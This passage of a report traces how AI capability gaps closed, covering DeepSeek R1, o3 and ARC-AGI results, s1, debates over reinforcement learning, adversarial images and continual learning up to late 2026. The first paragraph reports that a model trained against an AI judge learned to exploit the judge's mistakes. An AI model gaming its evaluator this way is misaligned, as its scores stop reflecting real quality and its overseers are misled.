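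The gains were uneven. R1 was hardly better than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model at software engineering. The developers had done little reinforcement learning on those tasks because checking an answer takes a long time. For writing, they had no reliable automatic check. When they used another model as the judge, the model being trained learned to exploit the judge's mistakes over long training.

### o1 and o3 on the ARC puzzles

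Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* puts the best o1 score on ARC-AGI at 32 percent. Purpose-built systems still scored higher. ARC Prize (2024) reports that one such system, which combined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an evolutionary search over programs, reached 53 percent, and that the best entry in the foundation's 2024 contest reached 55.5 percent.

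OpenAI had the foundation test o3 at two levels of computation:

| Attempts per puzzle | Score (percent) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5 | $4,560 |

Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both cases, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer ones. Human solvers cost about $5 per puzzle.

Chollet called this a qualitative shift and wrote that "architecture is everything", since no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to these scores. He guessed that o3, whose design OpenAI had not published, searches through many possible chains of thought and uses a second model to judge them. DeepSeek's result shows that an ordinary network can produce long, self-correcting reasoning without such a search, so o3 may not have had a new architecture in the sense used here.

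The o3 result is also weaker evidence about reasoning training than it looks. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75 percent of the public practice puzzles, and the foundation could not compare it with a version that had not been trained on them. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

### A thousand examples

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), released in the same month as DeepSeek's paper, produced a strong reasoning model with almost no additional training. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. The resulting model beat o1-preview, the early version of o1, by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics.

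They also controlled how long the model reasoned, either by cutting the reasoning off and making the model answer or by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. Adding "Wait" raised the score on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 percent, about two more problems out of 30.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such models came from cutting the shorter attempts off early. Stopping a model early lowers its accuracy, so a graph of accuracy against length slopes upwards even if extending a finished answer does little. Models that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning do exceed their earlier best accuracy when they write more.

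*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from s1's 1,000 examples that the ability to reason is latent in the pre-trained weights. That is plausible, since a thousand examples can hardly teach much mathematics. But the examples came from a model that had already learned to reason at length. s1 therefore established that a little training can copy the results of the new training stage once another model has gone through it, but not that the stage was unnecessary.

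### New ability, or old ability brought out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, put the question in a form that an experiment could answer. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

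If a model gets a problem right once in a hundred attempts on average, it has a 1 percent chance of solving it in one attempt (k = 1) and a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (k = 256). Scores at large k therefore measure whether a model can solve a problem at all, while scores at k = 1 measure how reliably it does so.

One study compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with copies trained further with reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained copies did better. Within tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

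An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 2 percent of attempts, while the trained copy solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the copy's average success rate is 45 percent and the original's is 2 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the original almost certainly solves both, while the copy still solves only the first.

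With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, the set of school word problems. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. The pattern also held for programming, where guessing is very unlikely to work because the code must pass every test. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and somewhat narrows the range of those solutions. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did add new solutions.

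DeepSeek's account fits this fairly well. Guo and colleagues write that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and acknowledge that the web pages in their pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

The conclusion, though, applies only to the training that Yue and colleagues studied. They acknowledge this and call for longer training and for tasks with many rounds of interaction. Most of their mathematics models were trained on GSM8K and a set of competition problems that the base models could often already solve. A model can't learn from problems it always fails, so its gains depend on which problems it is given. A curriculum can help by starting with easier problems and moving to harder ones once the model sometimes solves them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that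 such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* makes a similar case for training models on the parts of a task.

Part of the dispute also goes away on longer tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the original model gets each step right 10 percent of the time while the trained model gets each right 90 percent of the time. On any single step, training has only made an existing ability more reliable. But the chance of completing the whole task rises from one in ten billion to about one in three, and the original model would not have succeeded in any realistic number of attempts. It seems fair to call that a new ability.

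By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A few hundred samples from a base model would be very unlikely to contain that proof. But GPT-5.6 differs from 2025 models in more than its reinforcement learning, so the proof doesn't show what the training stage contributed.

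### A small change or a paradigm shift?

This can reasonably be called a small change. DeepSeek kept its existing network. The method of having models write out their reasoning steps had been public since 2021, and the training algorithm was a simplified version of one from 2017. The scoring rule for mathematics was essentially a check that the final answer was right. DeepSeek published a competitor about four months after o1 showed that the idea worked.

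The case for a paradigm shift is that developers gained two new ways to improve performance with more computation. Until 2024 they had relied mainly on making pre-training bigger, which raised scores on ARC-AGI by 5 points in four years. The new ways were reinforcement learning and longer or more numerous attempts at answer time. Chain-of-thought prompting had already made it possible in principle to use more computation at answer time, but a model that has only been prompted soon runs out of useful things to write. After reinforcement learning, thousands of extra tokens kept improving the answers.

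Both descriptions are accurate, the first of how much of the design had to change and the second of how much further computation helps afterwards. Such a change is hard to anticipate because the parts looked small and familiar in advance, yet the effect was as large as one would expect from a new architecture. The effect was narrower than the transformer's, however, because the training works best where a program can check the answer.

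### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) that the new models had a hard limit. They tested the models on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

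The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, or roughly 100 to 200 moves. They also wrote less on larger puzzles. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40, long before the text reached its length limit, so the limit doesn't explain the failures.

In his essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus saw this as confirmation of what he had argued since the 1990s, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data but fail outside it. He also pointed out that a conventional program had solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957.

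Critics objected to the design of the tests. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, have no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several leading models for a short program that prints the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, rather than the full list of 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy in preliminary tests. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a puzzle with a shorter solution may require search.

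The River Crossing objection is correct, but the program is less convincing as a rebuttal. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model may have seen the solution many times. Knowing a procedure is also different from carrying it out without mistakes, and the Apple tests did find a weakness in carrying it out.

"Collapse" may be the wrong word, though. Suppose a model gets each move wrong 1 percent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It would then finish seven disks in 28 percent of attempts, eight disks in 8 percent and ten disks almost never, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A small, constant error rate can therefore produce a sudden drop in success. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the larger puzzles, but it means the drop alone is not evidence of a limit on reasoning. As with long multiplication, developers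 could shift the drop to larger puzzles by making each step more accurate.

They have probably done so. Nobody seems to have published results for late-2026 models on the same puzzles, so the evidence is indirect. In October 2026, models could do exact 20-digit multiplication, which takes hundreds of small steps per product by long multiplication. A model that accurate should manage the 255 moves for eight disks.

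### The ARC-AGI record since o3

The foundation replaced its puzzles as models got better at solving them. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format with harder rules, and Chollet expected o3 to score under 30 percent on it. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

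GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8 percent, and OpenAI found that two settings tripled this score. The Decoder explains that the official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's settings changed how the model was used, keeping its reasoning and summarizing older material when the text grew too long. The foundation replied that it leaves out such company-specific features to keep the comparison fair, but it now publishes both kinds of result.

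The table shows scores as percentages. For the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other three models' scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. All other scores come from ARC Prize's results page.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, company's settings | ARC-AGI-3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.9 | 62.7 |
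| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 | 70.3 |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry only its written notes from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent under this limit, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. When it could keep its reasoning between moves, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to none. Keeping earlier reasoning apparently mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

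The standard scores are still far higher than those of the spring models, so the settings explain only part of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on that measure even after models could finish the games. It does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

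Much smaller systems have also advanced on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that the top score in the foundation's contest, where entries have to run offline, rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. As in 2024, systems built for the puzzles offered a second way to solve them, so success doesn't require a leading language model.

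Neither competition mathematics nor research-level problems are much of a test for the leading models anymore. Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to QbitAI's September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score was about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a revised version fourteen months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not separate their contributions. DeepSeek's rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent is smaller, but it is better evidence for the training stage, because both scores come from the same base model, before and after that training.

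## Gaps still open: adversarial images and learning after deployment

Most of the gaps described so far have closed or become much smaller, but two others have lasted longer. The first is that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier, a network that names what a picture shows, give a wrong answer. Researchers have worked on this problem since 2013. The second is that a language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so it can't build up skill on the job as a new employee does.

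### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues documented the first gap in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice, and a well-known classifier then labelled a school bus and several other things as ostriches. Many of these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness wasn't limited to one badly trained network.

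Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that networks are vulnerable to adversarial images because they add up many weighted inputs, so small changes that all push the sum the same way can have a large total effect. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, the weights have an average size of 0.1, and every number shifts by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the sum. Each shift adds about 0.003, but together they add about 9. Random noise of the same size would typically move the sum by about 0.2, because most of its effects cancel out. A classifier can therefore cope well with noisy pictures and still fail on deliberately altered ones.

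### Defences that failed on re-evaluation

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues developed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training minimizes the error on each picture. Adversarial training minimizes the error on the worst version of the picture that lies within a fixed limit:

minimize over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with every entry of δ no larger than ε

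Here θ stands for the weights, x for the picture, y for its correct label, δ for the alteration and L for the error. This is a component change because the architecture can stay the same, but it makes training much slower.

Other defences looked better at first and then failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. Seven made damaging alterations harder for the standard tests to find but did not eliminate them. Under tests adapted to each defence, six of the seven failed completely and the other partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 more, even though their developers had tried to test them against attacks tailored to their designs. These tests search for a picture that fools the network, and an unsuccessful search may only mean that the search was poor.

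RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now applies a standard set of strong tests. Its best-known category uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps out of 255. The table gives approximate percentages of pictures classified correctly. The 2017 figures come from that study's own tests, which were slightly easier.

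| Network | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95 | 0 |
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87 | 46 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 94 | 74 |

Seven years of larger networks, more training pictures and better training recipes had narrowed the gap but not closed it. The best undefended classifiers get nearly all ordinary pictures right. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that further scaling would be extremely expensive and that accuracy on altered pictures would level off at about 90 percent. They estimated that people would also score about 90 percent, because some alterations really make a small picture look like something else. A fair target is therefore about 90 percent, which leaves a gap of about 16 points. These figures cover only one type of alteration, with a limit the defender knows in advance.

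Researchers test for this gap differently from the others. A model can close a gap in multiplication by getting nearly all problems right, but here an opponent looks for the images the model gets wrong, so even a model that rarely makes mistakes can fail.

### Learning one task and losing another

Continual learning means gaining new knowledge and skills over time while keeping the old ones. Neural networks are bad at this because training on a new task can erase what they learned on an earlier one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

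A network with two weights is enough to show it. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. In task A, the input (1, 1) should give 2. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until each is 1. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the error and stays at 1, while w₁ rises to 3.

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
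|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B together | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The last row shows that the network had enough capacity for both tasks. It lost task A because training on B did not penalize errors on A. Large networks have the same problem, since many skills share the same weights. The online magazine Transformer reports in *Teaching AI to learn* that researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that it may be even worse in larger language models.

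### Why deployed models have frozen weights

Mixing old examples with new ones, as in the last row, prevents much of the forgetting, but it makes every update take more compute. Developers therefore train a model in large stages and freeze the weights before release.

They also have reasons to keep the weights frozen. If a chatbot learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, as Transformer points out. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that a company saves money by running many users' requests together through one set of weights, and would lose that saving if each user's copy learned different things.

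Some deployed systems keep learning, but they have narrow jobs. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to computer code. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which suggestions programmers accept. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual-learning methods on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning. Existing methods can therefore already be worth using for a well-defined prediction task, but a general assistant has to learn many different things, often from only a few examples of each.

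### Notes, retrieval and adapters

The simplest workaround is to put new information in the context window, which now holds a million tokens in some models. A model can pick up a writing style or an unfamiliar notation from a few examples in the window without any change to its weights, but it loses what it learned when the session ends.

Keeping everything in the context window would also take a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, while pre-training left only about 0.075 bits per token in its weights. A million tokens of context would fill about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the space the model's weights take up.

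Developers therefore have models write notes. Chatbots summarize past conversations and load the summary into the next one, and coding agents read a file of instructions at the start of each session. With retrieval, the model looks up relevant documents in a database or on the web when it needs them. These methods work well for facts and preferences, which are easy to write down, but are less suited to skills. Patel compares these methods to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, writing down what went wrong and handing the notes to another student who has never played.

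Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does train new weights, but it keeps them separate from the old ones. For a table of weights W with d rows and d columns, it learns two thin tables, A with d rows and r columns and B with r rows and d columns, and uses

W + AB

in place of W. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Removing it restores the original model exactly. According to Transformer, adapters work for small updates but can't handle large changes in skill.

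All of these are small changes in this report's terms. They have made frozen models far more useful, but the models themselves still don't improve with practice.

### Titans and Hope

Researchers at Google have proposed new architectures in which some weights keep changing during use. Titans, published at the end of 2024, adds a small memory network to a model that otherwise stays frozen. The memory M learns to return a value v when it receives a key k. For each new piece of text, it adjusts its own weights θ roughly like this:

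θ ← (1 − α)θ − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

The last term is an ordinary step of gradient descent, with step size η. If the memory already predicts v well, the error is small and the memory changes little, while surprising text changes it more. The factor α makes old memories fade. The full method also carries over part of the previous step. The main training teaches the model which keys and values to use and how fast to forget.

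Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this idea to most of the network. In an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to every token, but the weights stay fixed after training. The paper's Hope model adds a chain of blocks that update at speeds between these two extremes. One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, so the fast blocks learn new material while the slow ones retain earlier learning.

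*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the size and results of the largest experiments. BABILong tests whether a model can combine facts scattered through a very long text.

| Design | Parameters | Training tokens | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million | 30 billion | Over 90 percent on BABILong at 1 million tokens, after fine-tuning |
| Hope | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | Over 90 percent on BABILong at 10 million tokens, after fine-tuning |
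| Hope's blocks added to Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 billion extra | Learned two languages in turn and kept most of the first |

The result in the last row bears most directly on forgetting. The model learned, one after the other, to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from its pre-training data. An ordinary model that learned them from its context window lost most of its gains when it had to handle both in turn. With three levels of memory, the modified model did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone.

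The BABILong results are impressive, but they mainly concern long context. Ordinary attention was still better than the attention-free version of Hope at finding single facts in a text, and the models are tiny by current standards. The roboticist Chris Paxton, quoted by Transformer, thought Hope "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the magazine that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still had to prepare neat training data for the model, whereas a human learner collects experience, works out what the problem is and fits the lesson into what they already know. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that it was enough.

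### A sleep phase

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, added a phase in which the model stops taking in new data and works on what it has already learned. The first part moves knowledge from a fast-changing block to a slower one:

1. Compute the fast block's next update, but don't apply it yet.
2. Add a small low-rank adapter to the slower block.
3. Train only this adapter, until the updated model behaves like the model did before the update. The training text comes from the model itself.
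4. Apply the update, and clear the adapters that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block.

Freezing the older weights in step 3 protects what they store. The price is that the slower block uses more parameters after each sleep.

In the second part, called dreaming, the model writes its own study material about the new information. Copies of the model train on the most promising pieces, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing pieces that improve a copy's performance. Dreaming builds on an earlier method called SEAL.

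Behrouz and colleagues trained a model on passages, then tested whether it could answer questions about them without access to the text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

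Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, and SEAL already provided most of that gain. Even with the full method, the model wrongly answered more than half of the questions about texts it had just studied. The method did better on the two languages, where three sleep stages nearly eliminated the loss from learning one after the other. On at least one of the languages, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than keeping the examples in context. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method works on models as large as the leading ones.

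### Eight methods, no overall winner

A broader comparison from July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The methods included rewriting the prompt, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and compressing the context. The best method depended on what changed.

In the classic kind of test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. A method called GEPA, which repeatedly improves the prompt, raised the finance score by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of the gain vanished during the biology stage. The weights had not changed, so forgetting can also happen in written instructions. The best method here was self-distillation, in which the model learns new material while staying close to the predictions of its earlier version. It was the only method to finish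 with all three scores at or above where they started.

The same method did badly when facts changed. In a test using monthly copies of Wikipedia, the model had to learn the facts that had changed while keeping those that had not. With self-distillation, its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GEPA learned the most new facts but also made the model worse on unchanged ones. Reinforcement learning was the only weight-changing method that improved on new facts without getting worse on unchanged ones. But it did worse at predicting share prices from company reports, because the feedback is mostly noise.

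The test closest to ordinary work used chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. Notes on earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from zero to 40 percent on three-step chains, but only to 6.7 percent on ten-step chains.

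This makes it less likely that one small fix will close the gap, since a method that protects old knowledge will tend to protect outdated knowledge too. But larger models might do better with the same methods, because they are much better at using notes and context.

### A bottleneck, or a gap that scale will cover?

In June 2025 Patel, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning a huge bottleneck. He argued that a person becomes valuable at work by noticing mistakes and improving over months, while a language model starts each session with the same abilities. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

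Transformer reports more optimistic views from two people at Anthropic. Chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither gave a test that could settle whether he was right.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the problem needed a separate solution. He expected larger systems with better context to become indistinguishable from ones that learn as people do. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games partly support this view, because the model had to work out each game within the session.

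Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks learning in context can't replace updating the weights. He argues that a model can use a set of complex ideas fluently only if they are already in its weights, so it could not cope with a context window full of unfamiliar, interlocking concepts. On this view, frozen models working in isolation for the equivalent of a century could not build up a new science, however long their context. He also says a model can't learn to imitate continual learning, because the only way to find out what a learning process produces after millions of updates is to carry out the updates. The disagreement depends on how much new material a model can learn in context before it needs to change its weights. Short games and proofs that use mostly known mathematics are weak tests of that.

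By June 2026, Patel thought the problem was closely tied to how much data learning requires. Models learn quickly from a few examples in context but need far more to learn by updating their weights, and one user's work provides little data. He suggested distillation as a possible remedy, in which the base model would learn to predict what a copy with a week of experience would do. If this works, it would add a new training stage and could leave the architecture much the same. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says the forgetting itself is "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop.

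### Was it solved in 2026?

Evidence from the last months of 2026 suggests that learning after deployment was still an unsolved problem. On 27 October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models as "largely static" once deployed. Google Research was promoting a remedy, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but Google is also one of the companies best placed to have solved it.

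A month later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that models still lacked basic learning capabilities and that this limited their productivity. He said GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but could not be his video editor. This is one user's judgement, but video editing is the kind of work in which someone has to learn an employer's preferences over time.

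Douglas's prediction looks wrong if "satisfying" means that a widely used assistant learns from its work and stores what it learns in its weights. But the prediction has a few weeks left, and a laboratory may have an unreleased method. "Satisfying" is also vague enough that some people may count better notes and longer context as a solution.

Patel nevertheless shortened his forecast during the autumn. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) says that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his forecast because he had come to believe that AI would soon do most AI research and that the faster progress would remove the remaining weaknesses, not because he had seen a breakthrough in continual learning.

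## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists twelve gaps in the order they were first documented. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on judgement. A fix is "broad" if it works for most variations of the task and "narrow" if it works for only some.

| Gap | Documented | Change that closed or narrowed it | First fix in research | In leading models | Reach of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
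| Exclusive-or in single-layer networks | 1969 | new architecture and learning rule* | 1985 | 1986* | broad |
| Learning after deployment | about 1990* | none yet | none yet | still open | missing |
| Adversarial images | 2013 | component change, partial | 2017 | still open | narrow |
| Long sentences in translation | 2014 | component change* | 2014 | by 2017 | broad |
| Inputs longer than those in training | 2017* | component changes, partial | 2024* | still open | narrow |
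| Recombining words (SCAN) | 2017 | change in use* | 2022* | 2022* | narrow |
| Parity | 2019* | change in use, or component change* | 2021* | undated | broad with written steps* |
| Multi-step reasoning | 2020* | new training stage | 2024 | 2024* | broad where answers can be checked |
| Long multiplication | 2020 | change in use, then scale and training* | 2021 | by October 2026* | broad with written steps |
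| Accepting very long texts | 2021* | component changes | 2022 to 2023* | 2025* | broad |
| Combining details in a picture | 2022 | unclear* | 2024* | 2025 | narrow* |
| Using very long texts | 2023 | change in use, partial | 2026* | still open | narrow |

Eight of the twelve gaps have closed, at least for the tasks on which researchers first documented them. Small changes were mainly responsible in four cases: long sentences, SCAN, parity and accepting long texts. Long multiplication needed a small change and then something more. Multi-step reasoning needed a new training stage, and exclusive-or needed a new learning method.

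Small changes closed between three and five of the eight gaps, and paradigm shifts closed between one and five, depending on how each change is labelled. Calling the new training stage a paradigm shift raises the paradigm-shift count from one to two, or to three if that stage also made multiplication reliable. Adding attention, which its inventors called a new architecture, and the new design of the image generator that won Alexander's bet would bring it to five.

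The transformer is missing from the third column, although Gundlach and colleagues credit it with most of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023. An architecture can reduce the compute needed to learn every task without being the change that closes any particular gap.

In most of the closed gaps, the network could already do each step, or could easily learn to, but it had no good way to keep and reuse intermediate results. Attention let the translation network look back at the source sentence. Writing out steps let models look back at the carries in multiplication and the running answer in parity. Reasoning training taught models to use thousands of such steps well.

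The open gaps have less in common. An opponent searches for pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Learning on the job may require changing the model's weights. Similar details compete for attention in a long document, and models fail on longer inputs for several reasons at once. Small changes have only provided workarounds for learning on the job, but they have narrowed the other three gaps.

### Which gaps get remembered

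Twelve cases are a tiny sample. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, found 14,648 papers on the limitations of language models published from 2022 to early 2025. Reasoning was the most studied limitation, followed by generalization, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), bias and security. Almost all the language-model cases in the table are about reasoning or generalization.

The record would look less tidy if it included hallucination. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) reported in March that models still often gave a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer, and that GPT-5.4 did so more than GPT-5.2. It also found that models had become much more accurate on a set of assistant tasks but hardly more consistent from one attempt to the next. Neither weakness has a date when it could be declared closed, so a history of closed gaps can easily leave both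 out.

Benchmarks add to this bias. Good benchmarks and reinforcement learning both need a clear task and an easy way to check answers. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that developers fit models to the benchmarks, so scores become nearly perfect while basic limits remain. *How to think about AI progress* (2025) makes the related economic point that people finish easier, shorter projects first. If so, the remaining gaps are harder on average than the ones that closed, and the past rate of closing overstates how quickly they will close.

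Another bias works in the opposite direction. Published failures often describe old models, so some gaps that look open in the literature have already closed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined thousands of papers that test language models and found that the median paper used models well behind the best ones available at the time. But about half of the abstracts it audited drew conclusions about "AI" in general. In medical research, the average time between a model's release and the publication of a study using it grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in the spring of 2026, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026).

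The fairest test would start from a list of failures that someone wrote down before knowing the outcome. Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break many of the defences against adversarial images, urged sceptics to do this. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) names four limits that people might believe in. By his account, models had already partly passed three, including the limit on how many steps ahead they could reason. The fourth was an inability to produce new knowledge, which he called perhaps the last barrier he could think of.

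A year later the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Only this fourth limit was a real prediction, since Carlini knew about the other three when he made the list. One success is weak evidence about how often such limits are overcome, but it isn't biased by hindsight.

### What a small change really costs

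Davidson and colleagues avoided part of the problem by starting from remedies instead of gaps. They surveyed improvements made after pre-training, such as tool use, better prompts, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. Most gave a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some above 20, with little extra training. The table gives five examples.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (percent of original) | Cost of answering (multiple) |
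|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05 | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific texts | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10 | 1 |
| InstructGPT | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3 | 1 |

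Where they could, Davidson and colleagues searched other people's published results for cases where an improvement let a small model beat a larger one. For example, the trained checker let a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter one. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the checker's gain was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training compute.

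Where no such pair existed, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In one case, 200 times more compute raised a score by 20 points, and a better way of training the checker raised it by 8. The gain was therefore about

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Under the same assumption, the estimated gain from combining cleaner data with voting among several answers was 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures were implausibly high and had more confidence in the typical size of the gains than in any single estimate.

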